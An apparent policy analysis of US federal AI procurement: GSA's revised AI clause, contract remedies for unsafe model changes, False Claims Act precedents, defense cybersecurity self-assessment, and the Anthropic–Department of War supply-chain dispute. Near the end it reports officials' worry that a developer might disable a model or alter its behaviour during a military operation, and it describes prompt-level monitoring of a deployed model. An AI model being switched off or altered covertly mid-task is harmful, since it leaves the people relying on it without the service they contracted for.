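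Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, identifies the same difficulty in the June draft's data rules. The contractor first decided whether a record counted as government data, and the government could only request existing documents about that decision. The contractor did not have to record that it had made a decision, and as Tillipman writes, "no one requests what they do not know happened." The notice rule similarly depends on the contractor's private judgment about whether a change is material.

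Suppliers disliked the rule for other reasons. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to replace the June draft's "material change" wording with a standard based on risk. GovWin IQ warned that small firms might struggle to keep up with notices when their vendors update often. The word "material" helps protect small firms from having to report every trivial update, but careless firms can also use it as an excuse for not reporting changes. The benefits agency could settle the matter by stating in its order that any change that raises the rate of harmful answers by half a percentage point is material.

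### Time to test a replacement

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the successor alongside the old model. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor must also try to provide the successor's documentation. An agency would notice immediately if it got no access, but it would still have to show that the contractor had not made reasonable efforts.

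These periods limit how much testing the agency can do. If two specialists each grade every answer, at ten minutes an answer, they could finish the 773-answer test in about 16 working days, which fits into 30 calendar days. They could barely finish the 473-answer test in 15 calendar days. The full acceptance test would need more graders. The agency should also agree with the supplier on what counts as a major version, because developers choose their own version numbers.

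Access to both models at once makes a small test more informative, because the agency can give them the same questions. Suppose that on 12 questions only the new model gives a harmful answer, and on two only the old model does. If the models were equally safe, the new one would do this badly or worse on those 14 questions less than 1% of the time (106 of the 16,384 possible outcomes). The agency would therefore have good evidence that the new model was less safe, even if it didn't know either model's overall rate of harmful answers precisely.

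If another company controls when a model is retired, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. For the Claude model retired in November, a contractor that received Anthropic's notice on September 30 could have waited until October 7 to tell the agency, leaving it 54 days to prepare. Another developer might give its customers much less notice.

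### Testing rights and suspension

The government can run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content," and any other factor it chooses. Zava points out that the government can test the system as configured for its users, and that the contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. The results would therefore reflect the integrator's documents and filters, unlike a score on USAi.

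A contractor would breach this provision by blocking the assessment or refusing to supply an interface it could easily provide. The agency would know at once, as it would with its own testing term. A poor result alone is not a breach, because the provision sets no passing score. If the assistant gave harmful answers to 3% of the questions, the agency would need its own 1% limit to show that the contractor had failed to deliver what it promised.

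A supplier could dispute whether "automated" covers the agency's plan to have software put the questions to the assistant and people grade the answers. The objection would be weak, because the grading takes place after the assistant has replied, but the agency should state in its order that specialists may grade the results.

For agents, the clause also requires a summary of recorded intermediate steps, including which model handled a request and which sources the system retrieved. If the benefits assistant sends questions to different models, the agency could learn from this summary that the supplier had quietly moved half of them to a cheaper one. This requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the contract is awarded, the contractor can provide an interim method while it makes its best efforts to develop the capability.

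Suppliers had reason to worry about secret tests, but under the June draft the government could keep its benchmarks confidential only until it took adverse action, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. This sensibly kept the questions secret during testing while letting a supplier that lost business over a result check whether the test was sound.

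The government can also suspend use of the model "at any time" without first proving a breach, which makes suspension the fastest protection in the clause. If the assistant started telling claimants the wrong appeal deadline, the agency could switch it off the same day and investigate later. Will reports that the June draft allowed suspension only for performance problems, and only until the supplier fixed them.

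Suspension would still create a lot of work for the agency. If an assistant resolves 80% of 100,000 monthly questions, suspending it would send 80,000 questions a month back to staff. At ten minutes each, that is more than 80 full-time employees' work. The agency can make its threat to suspend more credible by keeping the previous version available or keeping staff in reserve. The order should also state whether the agency pays during a suspension and who can impose one. The clause gives the right to "the Government", which could mean GSA or the agency that uses the product.

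### Reporting violations

A contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. M-24-18 used the same figure for serious AI incidents, but this duty covers only violations of the clause. If a contractor used government data to train its commercial model, it would have to report that. If the benefits assistant misled thousands of claimants without violating the clause, the 72-hour duty would not apply.

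A contractor that misses the seven-day deadline for reporting a harmful change may have committed a material violation, which it would then have 72 hours to report. The 72-hour rule helps when the contractor's lawyers discover a problem that its engineers didn't mention. It does little against a company that intends to hide the problem, which the agency would probably learn about from a former employee, a subcontractor or its own tests. The contractor would then have to explain two failures to report, which should weaken any claim that it made an honest mistake.

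### Reasonable efforts on factual answers

Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) describes GSA's June draft as requiring contractors to ensure that deployed models were truthful and nonpartisan. The final clause replaces this with the weaker "reasonable efforts" standard, which covers accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It also requires that uncertainty be acknowledged where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

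A single false answer would rarely prove a breach of that standard. The agency would have a better case if the integrator had received repeated complaints about the same wrong deadline and done nothing. Until the agency had the integrator's records to prove this, suspension would be safer than accusing the company of a breach.

The change also reduced the room for political pressure but did not eliminate it. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the near disappearance of the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to testing them for "unsolicited ideological content" because nobody has defined the term. Quinn Anex-Ries of the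 Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought an administration could still interpret the accuracy wording broadly to pressure vendors.

The same sentence authorizes tests for both safety and ideology, so an official could suspend a model for giving dangerous medical advice or for its answer about a political controversy. If suppliers expect ideological tests, they may resist the whole provision, including the safety tests that a careful agency needs.

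### The 25% cap

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the costs of decommissioning the system. The final clause caps this payment at 25% of the affected order's value. The cap would be $1 million for a $4 million benefits assistant, but only 25 cents for one of the $1 deals that GSA negotiated in 2025.

The cap applies only when the agency terminates for cause, which requires it to prove one of the breaches above or a breach of the agency's own terms. It also appears to limit only decommissioning costs, not other losses the agency might claim. A limit was reasonable for small integrators, since moving a large agency to a new system could cost more than they earned from the order. But the agency would have to pay anything above the cap, which gives it another reason to tolerate a failing product.

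At closeout, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The benefits agency should copy its graded answers and system records first, because the deletion could destroy evidence the agency needs for a dispute about the termination.

### The developer behind the seller

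Flowdown was among the most contested parts of the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that GSA had written the clause as if contractors owned the models they sold, when most are integrators. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit how far the clause applies to companies that provide or operate services built on language models, because many of them probably could not comply.

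In June, GSA tried to assign duties by role, with separate terms for model developers, system operators, integrators and service providers (Holland & Knight, 2026). Nvidia, whose open models other companies can run themselves, argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed. The final clause flows down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model, if they handle government data.

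Whether the developer is bound therefore depends on where the model runs:

- If the benefits assistant sends questions to the developer's own servers, the developer handles government data, and the integrator must include the clause in their agreement.
- If the integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer has no duties under the clause. It also has no way to change that copy of the model, so the agency needs notice from the integrator instead.
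- If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never sees the questions, the cloud company is bound but the developer may not be. The developer can still decide to change or retire the model.

The data test works fairly well in the first two cases but leaves a gap in the third, where the company that decides what happens to the model may have no obligations to the government. Even in the first case, a developer can refuse to sign, and a small integrator has little power to persuade it. GSA requires the prime contractor to use its "best efforts" to check and oversee subcontractors, and to prove compliance through flowdown terms, subcontractors' written assurances and records of its checks. A contractor that never asked its developer about model changes would have trouble meeting that standard.

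### What GSA conceded

In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the June draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. One concern was that the rules on foreign control could exclude open-source AI, since a contractor may be unable to trace everyone who contributed to it. GSA responded by exempting fully open models and open-source components from the duty to pass those rules down, but it did not exempt models whose developers publish only the weights.

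GSA also removed most of the unbiased-AI wording, exempted contractors' internal tools, and weakened several absolute duties to "reasonable" or "best" efforts. It kept its rights to test and suspend, and broadened the right to suspend. These changes shift the burden of safety toward the buyer, because a supplier has to promise less about how its model behaves while the government has more freedom to stop using it. This suits agencies with skilled testers, but an agency without them may never learn that it has a reason to suspend the model.

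Tillipman criticized the June draft more for being unclear than for being strict. She wrote that GSA had "put down the sledgehammer and built a fence, without first locating the property line." Her main example was "government usage context", meaning information about how the government works that is revealed by its use of a model. GSA added a definition that closely resembles one she had proposed. But the safety provisions still have the same kind of problem, because whether a supplier has done anything wrong depends on the words "material" and "reasonable". Other agencies may copy the clause, as Tillipman expected, so these words could cause disputes well beyond GSA's contracts.

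The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed "many improvements" but said parts of the final clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

### Terms the benefits agency would have to add

The safety provisions set no maximum rate of harmful answers and do not require the model to pass a safety test before deployment. They give the government the right to test the model but do not require it to test or to publish the results. They also lack M-24-18's requirements on serious incidents and red-teaming. An agency could accept the whole clause, never test the model and not know that it was unsafe.

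The clause is still a useful base for two of the benefits agency's three terms. It supplies most of the testing right and part of the notice requirement. The agency has to add the 1% limit, the acceptance test and a duty to give notice before a change. The last of these might read:

> The contractor's record of every answer will include a code that identifies the model version, filters, documents and standing instructions used. The contractor will notify the agency at least 30 days before changing any of them, or within one business day after an urgent security fix. If another company controls the change, the contractor will pass on that company's notice within one business day of receiving it.

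The 30-day duty may need a deviation. The code is easier to justify as a feature of the product, and it makes a breach much easier to prove. If the code changes on June 3 and the agency has received no notice, the agency's records show the breach.

A developer could still alter a model without changing its version name, so the integrator's code would stay the same. To catch that, the agency could use its right to run automated assessments and ask the assistant the same confidential questions every week. If the answers changed suddenly, the agency would have reason to ask the supplier for an explanation and have specialists grade a larger sample. The change alone would not prove that the model had been altered, since a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

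## Imposing consequences for a breach

Suppose the benefits agency pays an integrator $250,000 a quarter for the assistant, or $4 million over four years. The assistant passes its acceptance test in March. On July 1 the integrator switches to a new version of the model without telling the agency, and the rate of harmful answers rises to 3%. At the end of September, specialists grade the quarter's random sample of 2,000 live answers and find 60 harmful ones, from which they estimate a true rate between about 2.3% and 3.8%. Claimants have probably received about 9,000 harmful answers that quarter, though the contract allowed fewer than 3,000.

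The integrator has breached both the 1% limit and the duty to give notice. A clause like GSA's would let the agency stop using the model at once. To make the integrator repair the damage or pay for it, the agency needs the remedies below, listed roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What the agency must show | Why it may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the work | The product or service does not meet the contract | It needs the product, or has already accepted it |
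| Demanding correction | The same | The supplier may be unable to fix the fault quickly |
| Cutting payment | The result that triggers a deduction, or how much less the service was worth | The sum may be too small to justify a dispute |
| Giving a poor performance rating | Facts that support the rating | The supplier will contest it, and the two still have to work together |
| Terminating for cause | A serious failure that the supplier did not fix after notice | It has no replacement, and the supplier can appeal |
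| Suspending or debarring the company | Evidence that the government needs protection from the company | Every agency loses access to the supplier |

### Rejection, correction and payment

An agency's right to reject a product is strongest before acceptance. Under the standard clause for commercial purchases, the agency can make a supplier repair or redo work that does not meet the contract, at no extra charge. If that is impossible, the agency can seek a lower price. After acceptance, the agency must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. An agency that skips its quarterly checks could therefore lose its rights over a fault that a check would have revealed.

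By October, rejection is of little use to the benefits agency because claimants have already relied on the summer's answers. Demanding correction is more useful. The agency can send the integrator its count and insist on a return to the earlier version of the model, which may take only days if the developer still offers it. If the developer has withdrawn it, the integrator has to find another fix while the agency either tolerates the errors or sends claimants back to its staff.

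Correction does not help claimants who have already received a wrong answer. To find them all, specialists would have to check about 300,000 answers. At ten minutes each, this would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 25 people. Screening the answers with another language model could greatly reduce this work. The agency can more easily make the integrator pay for the search if the contract already provides for it.

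The agency can easily cut payment if the contract ties the quarterly fee to the number of harmful answers. A count of 60 is far above the 29 that triggers the larger deduction in the earlier example. If that deduction is 30%, the integrator loses $75,000. Without that term, the agency would have to prove how much less the service was worth, and the integrator could point out that 97% of the answers were harmless.

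A $75,000 deduction may not change the integrator's behavior. If the new model saves it $100,000 a quarter, the integrator is still $25,000 ahead. The agency can't simply set the deduction high enough to deter a breach, because courts enforce damages fixed in advance only if they are a reasonable forecast of the buyer's loss, not a penalty. In this case, much of the loss falls on claimants rather than the agency.

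### Ratings and termination

Agencies record suppliers' performance in a government-wide database that other agencies consult when they compare offers. A count of 60 would support a low rating. But the integrator can reply to the rating and ask a more senior official to review it. A contracting officer who expects to work with the company for three more years may rate it "satisfactory" to avoid the argument. A low rating also matters little to a company that sells mainly to private customers.

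Before terminating a commercial contract for cause, a contracting officer normally has to describe the failure in writing and give the supplier time to fix it, often 10 days. If the supplier doesn't fix it, the agency can end the contract, refuse to pay for work it has not accepted and claim the extra cost of a replacement. If the replacement costs $200,000 a year more and three years remain on the contract, that claim could reach $600,000.

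The supplier can appeal a termination for default to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, where the government has to prove that the termination was justified. Courts have long called this kind of termination a "drastic sanction" that requires solid evidence. If the agency loses, the board or court treats the contract as if the government had ended it for its own convenience. The agency then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profits the supplier expected to make.

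An agency can also choose termination for convenience from the start, or decline to renew the contract when an option comes up, without having to prove a breach. This is often sensible for the agency, which gets rid of a bad product without a lawsuit. It is worse for other agencies considering the same supplier, because they will see no formal finding against it.

Waiting to enforce a requirement can weaken the agency's case. In *Gresham & Co. v. United States*, a 1972 decision of the Court of Claims, the government had bought dishwashing machines under contracts that called for automatic detergent dispensers. It repeatedly accepted machines without dispensers, then insisted on them. The court held that a requirement becomes "dead" if a buyer knowingly fails to enforce it for so long that the supplier reasonably believes it no longer applies. If the benefits agency paid the full fee for a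 year with the error rate at 3%, the integrator could make the same argument about the 1% limit.

### Excluding a company from federal contracts

FAR Subpart 9.4 governs suspension and debarment, the two ways of excluding a company from new federal contracts. A suspension usually lasts while the government investigates, and a debarment normally lasts up to three years. To debar a company that has no conviction or civil judgment against it, the government must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the company did something serious, such as willfully failing to perform a contract or performing badly on several.

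Exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a company can often avoid it by replacing the managers responsible and improving its controls. One unannounced update would rarely be enough to exclude the integrator. The agency would have a stronger case for exclusion if the integrator had also hidden earlier updates or altered the records of which model answered each question.

Exclusion is also least credible as a remedy against the companies that matter most. Agencies could replace a small integrator fairly easily. If they excluded the developer of a leading model, existing contracts could usually continue, but every agency that relied on the model would have to plan for its loss.

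We know of no case in which a federal agency has publicly ended an AI contract or penalized the supplier for breaching a safety term. This is weak evidence that suppliers comply, because agencies do not publish performance ratings or most payment deductions, and they can terminate a contract for convenience without mentioning any failure by the supplier. Also, few AI contracts have contained a measurable safety term for long enough for a dispute to arise.

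### Competitors and the public

A company that lost the competition with a safer assistant can't force the agency to use any of these remedies, because GAO does not review contract administration. The exception is a change so large that it amounts to a new purchase, which GAO judges by comparing the changed contract with the one companies originally competed for. If the benefits agency formally raised the limit from 1% to 3%, a rival could argue that the looser contract needed its own competition, since more companies could have met it. If the agency just ignores the breach, the rival has no change to protest, so the agency is less exposed to a protest than if it openly relaxed the requirement.

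Members of the public have even less power. A person who did not sign a contract can enforce it only as a third-party beneficiary, and must show that the parties intended to give them a right to its benefits. Courts rarely find that intent in government contracts, because nearly all of them benefit the public in some way. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city in New York State to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company failed to provide enough water, and the state's highest court held that the owner could not sue the company.

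The US Supreme Court took a similar view of federal agreements in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug makers had signed agreements with the Department of Health and Human Services that capped the prices they could charge certain clinics and hospitals. The county, which ran some of these facilities, said it had been overcharged. The Court refused to let the county sue, even though the price caps existed to benefit such facilities, because the agreements merely restated duties in a statute and Congress had left enforcement to the department.

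If the assistant misinforms a claimant, the claimant may also be unable to recover the lost benefits from the agency. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him outdated information, and he earned too much and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice from an official does not entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorized. A court would probably apply the same rule to wrong advice from software.

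The benefits agency could use the contract to let claimants sue the integrator. This would let the people with the strongest reason to enforce the contract do so. But the integrator would face an unpredictable number of lawsuits over 100,000 answers a month, so it would raise its price sharply or withdraw.

### The False Claims Act

Private individuals have one route to enforcement if the supplier has lied: the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with suppliers who were cheating the Union Army. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or uses a false statement to get a claim paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. A company found liable pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (in 2025) for each false claim.

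A private person can file the suit on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if the whistleblower pursues the case alone. Most whistleblowers are employees, who can see evidence that an outside tester can't, such as an engineer's email warning that the new model makes more mistakes.

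The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that many of the staff who treated her were unlicensed and not properly supervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific therapies and types of professional, without disclosing that its staff lacked the required qualifications.

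The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it omits, at least if it makes specific statements about the service and the omission turns them into misleading half-truths. But it called the materiality test "demanding". Labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant and does not settle the matter. If the government regularly refuses to pay when suppliers break a requirement, this is evidence that the requirement is material. If the government pays a claim in full although it knows about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement is not. (On reconsideration, the appeals court allowed the parents' case to continue.)

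OMB's instruction to identify the unbiased-AI requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" therefore helps the government but is not sufficient, because a court will also consider what agencies did when they learned of violations.

An agency's response to an alleged breach can decide whether a penalty survives in court, as a dispute over highway guardrails shows. Trinity Industries changed the design of a device that absorbs the impact when a car hits the end of a guardrail, and did not tell the Federal Highway Administration. Joshua Harman, a competitor, found out and sued under the False Claims Act. A jury decided against Trinity in 2014, and the judgment came to $663 million. But the highway agency, which by then knew of the allegations, had confirmed in writing that the device remained eligible for federal money. In 2017 the Fifth Circuit threw out the judgment, mainly for that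 reason.

Harman's case resembles the benefits example because it involved an unannounced change to a product that people's safety depended on. The highway agency may have been right that the changed device was safe. But an agency that kept paying because it had no alternative might have left much the same record. Some courts allow for this possibility. The Ninth Circuit let a case against the drug maker Gilead proceed even though the government had kept paying for its HIV drugs, because the government could have had other reasons to keep buying them.

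### Self-assessment in defense cybersecurity

Defense cybersecurity is the closest long-run test of letting suppliers check their own safety promises. Since 2017, Defense Department clause 252.204-7012 has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. For eight years the government relied largely on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

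Many defense contractors were not complying with cybersecurity requirements. At the defense secretary's request, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) audited a sample of 26 contractors. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the audit, published in 2019, found that companies did not consistently meet the requirements. In 2022, DoD OIG reviewed 10 research contractors and found violations at all 10. Neither sample was large, but DoD OIG published five audits between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent compliance.

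The auditors blamed contracting officers as well as suppliers. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Contractors Not Doing Enough to Protect CUI, Auditor Says*, the officers had not verified whether the companies met the standard. A newer rule required verification, but only for contracts awarded or modified after November 30, 2020. DoD OIG warned that problems under older contracts could remain undetected.

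In 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program to check that contractors met the existing requirements. Many contractors with sensitive information would need an assessment by an accredited outside company every three years. The first phase began on November 10, 2025 and allowed self-assessment. The second phase, which would have introduced outside assessments widely, was due on November 10, 2026.

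The Department of War suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) gives "prohibitive compliance costs" as the reason. According to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), the department also told officials in a companion memorandum to remove the outside certification requirement from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative modification. The 110 requirements still apply. Contractors must assess themselves every three years and affirm their compliance every year, and the government will carry out some assessments.

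The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessors. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach about $594,000. But as CSIS points out, much of that is the cost of meeting requirements these companies had accepted years earlier. A company that had truthfully reported that it complied would already have paid that part.

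By late 2025 the program had only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors for an industry of about 200,000 companies, though many of those companies would not have needed an outside assessment. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors, and warned that relying on waivers could undermine the program. A separate inspector general audit in 2025 found that the department had not properly vetted the assessors, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

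Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined several short- and medium-term steps. They include a possible restart of the second phase on a narrower scale, but at the end of October the department had neither approved the changes nor set a new deadline, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. The company also cites Federal News Network's account of 997 responses to the department's request for comments. Outside assessment was only one of several costs, and respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and confusion over which information they had to protect.

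### What the cybersecurity settlements punished

The False Claims Act has become more important now that outside certification is suspended. Contractors must still affirm their compliance to remain eligible for contracts, and Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that any overstatement could make a contractor liable. The table lists five settlements and the conduct the Justice Department alleged in each.

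| Company | Settlement | Alleged conduct | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in defense and NASA contracts | $2.61 million |
| MORSE Corp (2025) | $4.6 million | Reported a score of 104 out of 110, and waited almost a year to correct it after a consultant calculated −142 | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a system without the required protections for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts; Nightwing later bought the business | About $1.5 million |
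| Illumina (2025) | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities, and misrepresented their security | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | $875,000 | Ran a lab without antivirus software, and reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist | $201,250 |

All five cases began with suits by current or former employees. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* notes that liability comes from the false certification itself, so the government did not have to show that hackers had stolen anything. In MORSE's case, the company's self-assessment and an outsider's assessment differed by 246 points on a scale from −203 to 110.

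These cases probably deter some companies, but the audits suggest that the threat was not enough to make most of them comply. The five settlements total less than $33 million. Consider a small company that could spend $594,000 to meet the standard or falsely report that it already does. If it expects to pay $4.6 million when caught, compliance is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above about 13%. Legal fees, lost contracts and a damaged reputation would lower that threshold, but a company whose employees are unlikely to report it may still take the risk.

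### How far AI safety resembles cybersecurity

In both fields, the supplier usually learns of a failure before the agency does, and the agency has reasons not to look for one. A program office that finds a serious breach has to delay its work or keep using a product it knows is faulty. Enforcement also depends heavily on insiders. An engineer who sees a supplier install an untested model is in much the same position as the Georgia Tech employees who knew about the lab.

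The biggest difference is that cybersecurity has an agreed standard. NIST's 110 requirements include specific measures an assessor can check, such as requiring more than a password to log in. AI safety has no comparable list. If a supplier tells an agency that its model is "safe" or "reliable", a court would struggle to decide whether the statement is false, let alone whether the supplier knew it was. GSA's "reasonable efforts" standard has the same weakness. The security framework that Congress ordered for defense AI may eventually help with tampering and theft, but a secure model can still give a claimant the wrong deadline.

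A contract can fill part of this gap by setting its own standard, as the draft 1% term does. But that standard would cover only one agency's purchase, and a judge would have no body of assessors or earlier decisions to help interpret it. Illumina's case is the nearest precedent because it concerned the quality of a product the government bought, rather than the contractor's own network. Even in that case, the government alleged that the company had claimed to follow established security standards.

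An agency can check a chatbot more easily than it can check whether a contractor has protected its internal network, because it can grade the chatbot's answers without the supplier's help. The Defense Department needed thousands of outside assessments to check its suppliers, while the benefits agency needs a few specialists and a random sample of answers. The benefits agency has to keep sampling, however, because a model can change overnight, whereas a secure login system, once installed, will usually still be there next month.

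### A fraud case against the integrator

A rise to 3% is a breach of contract, but it is not fraud unless the integrator knowingly concealed it or lied about it. If the developer altered the model without telling anyone, the integrator probably did not knowingly make a false statement. If the integrator's engineers measured the higher rate in July and managers still sent a report showing a rate below 1%, the agency should refer the matter to its inspector general and the Justice Department, because a contracting officer has no authority to settle a fraud claim.

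An ordinary invoice for $250,000 is a poor basis for a fraud case because it contains no specific statement about the model. Following the example of the yearly cybersecurity affirmation, the agency could require the supplier to state on each invoice which version of the model was in use, when it last changed and what error rate the supplier last measured. Adding these details would take a few minutes, and it would be much easier to prove that one of them was false than to prove that a vague promise of quality was.

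The sums might still be too small to attract a whistleblower. If the court accepted that the breach reduced the quarter's value by $75,000, triple damages would be $225,000. The highest penalty for one invoice would bring the total to about $254,000, of which the whistleblower would receive between $38,000 and $76,000. Few people would risk a career for that, and few lawyers would spend years on the case. But if the integrator had lied for 12 quarters, triple damages would reach $2.7 million.

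The agency's conduct in the next few months could decide whether any case succeeds. In January the integrator will send its invoice for October to December. If the agency pays all $250,000 knowing that the rate is still 3%, the integrator's lawyers will cite the payment as evidence that the limit was not material, and will cite it again if the agency later terminates the contract. The contracting officer should pay only the reduced fee. A letter with the payment should give the latest count, set a date for correction and state that the agency has not waived the 1% limit.

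## When the supplier's safety limits conflict with the agency's demands

The benefits agency wants protections that its supplier would rather not promise. The Department of War had the opposite problem with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic insisted on two limits on how the department could use Claude, and the department wanted no limits beyond the law. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One court has since set aside one designation, and another court has upheld the other.

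### The 2025 agreement and the two prohibited uses

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of the "other transaction" agreements it signed with AI developers that year.

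By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the department had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while these two limits were in force, so it did not treat them as a security risk before the dispute.

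Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy, could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring could not block an answer.

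The benefits agency can at least grade its assistant's answers, but Anthropic had to rely on its customer's assurances. If a military unit had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only from an insider or a newspaper. It would then have had few remedies. A supplier can claim damages or decline to renew, but courts rarely order the federal government to obey a contract.

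### The "any lawful use" directive

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with information about Americans.

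On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This language takes away the supplier's right to object to uses that the law already allows, which matters most where the law sets few limits. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, for instance, and agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

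A meeting in December made the department more suspicious of Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials there to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

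In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

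Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the act would have required him to treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

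Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

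### Two statutes with different wording

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under one of the two statutes. The statutes differ in whom and what they cover, but both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

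| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Products covered | Those for national security systems | Covered information technology more broadly |
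| Main procedural safeguard | Consultation with procurement officials and notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin called the department's record "slim". The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the time she ruled, the department had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

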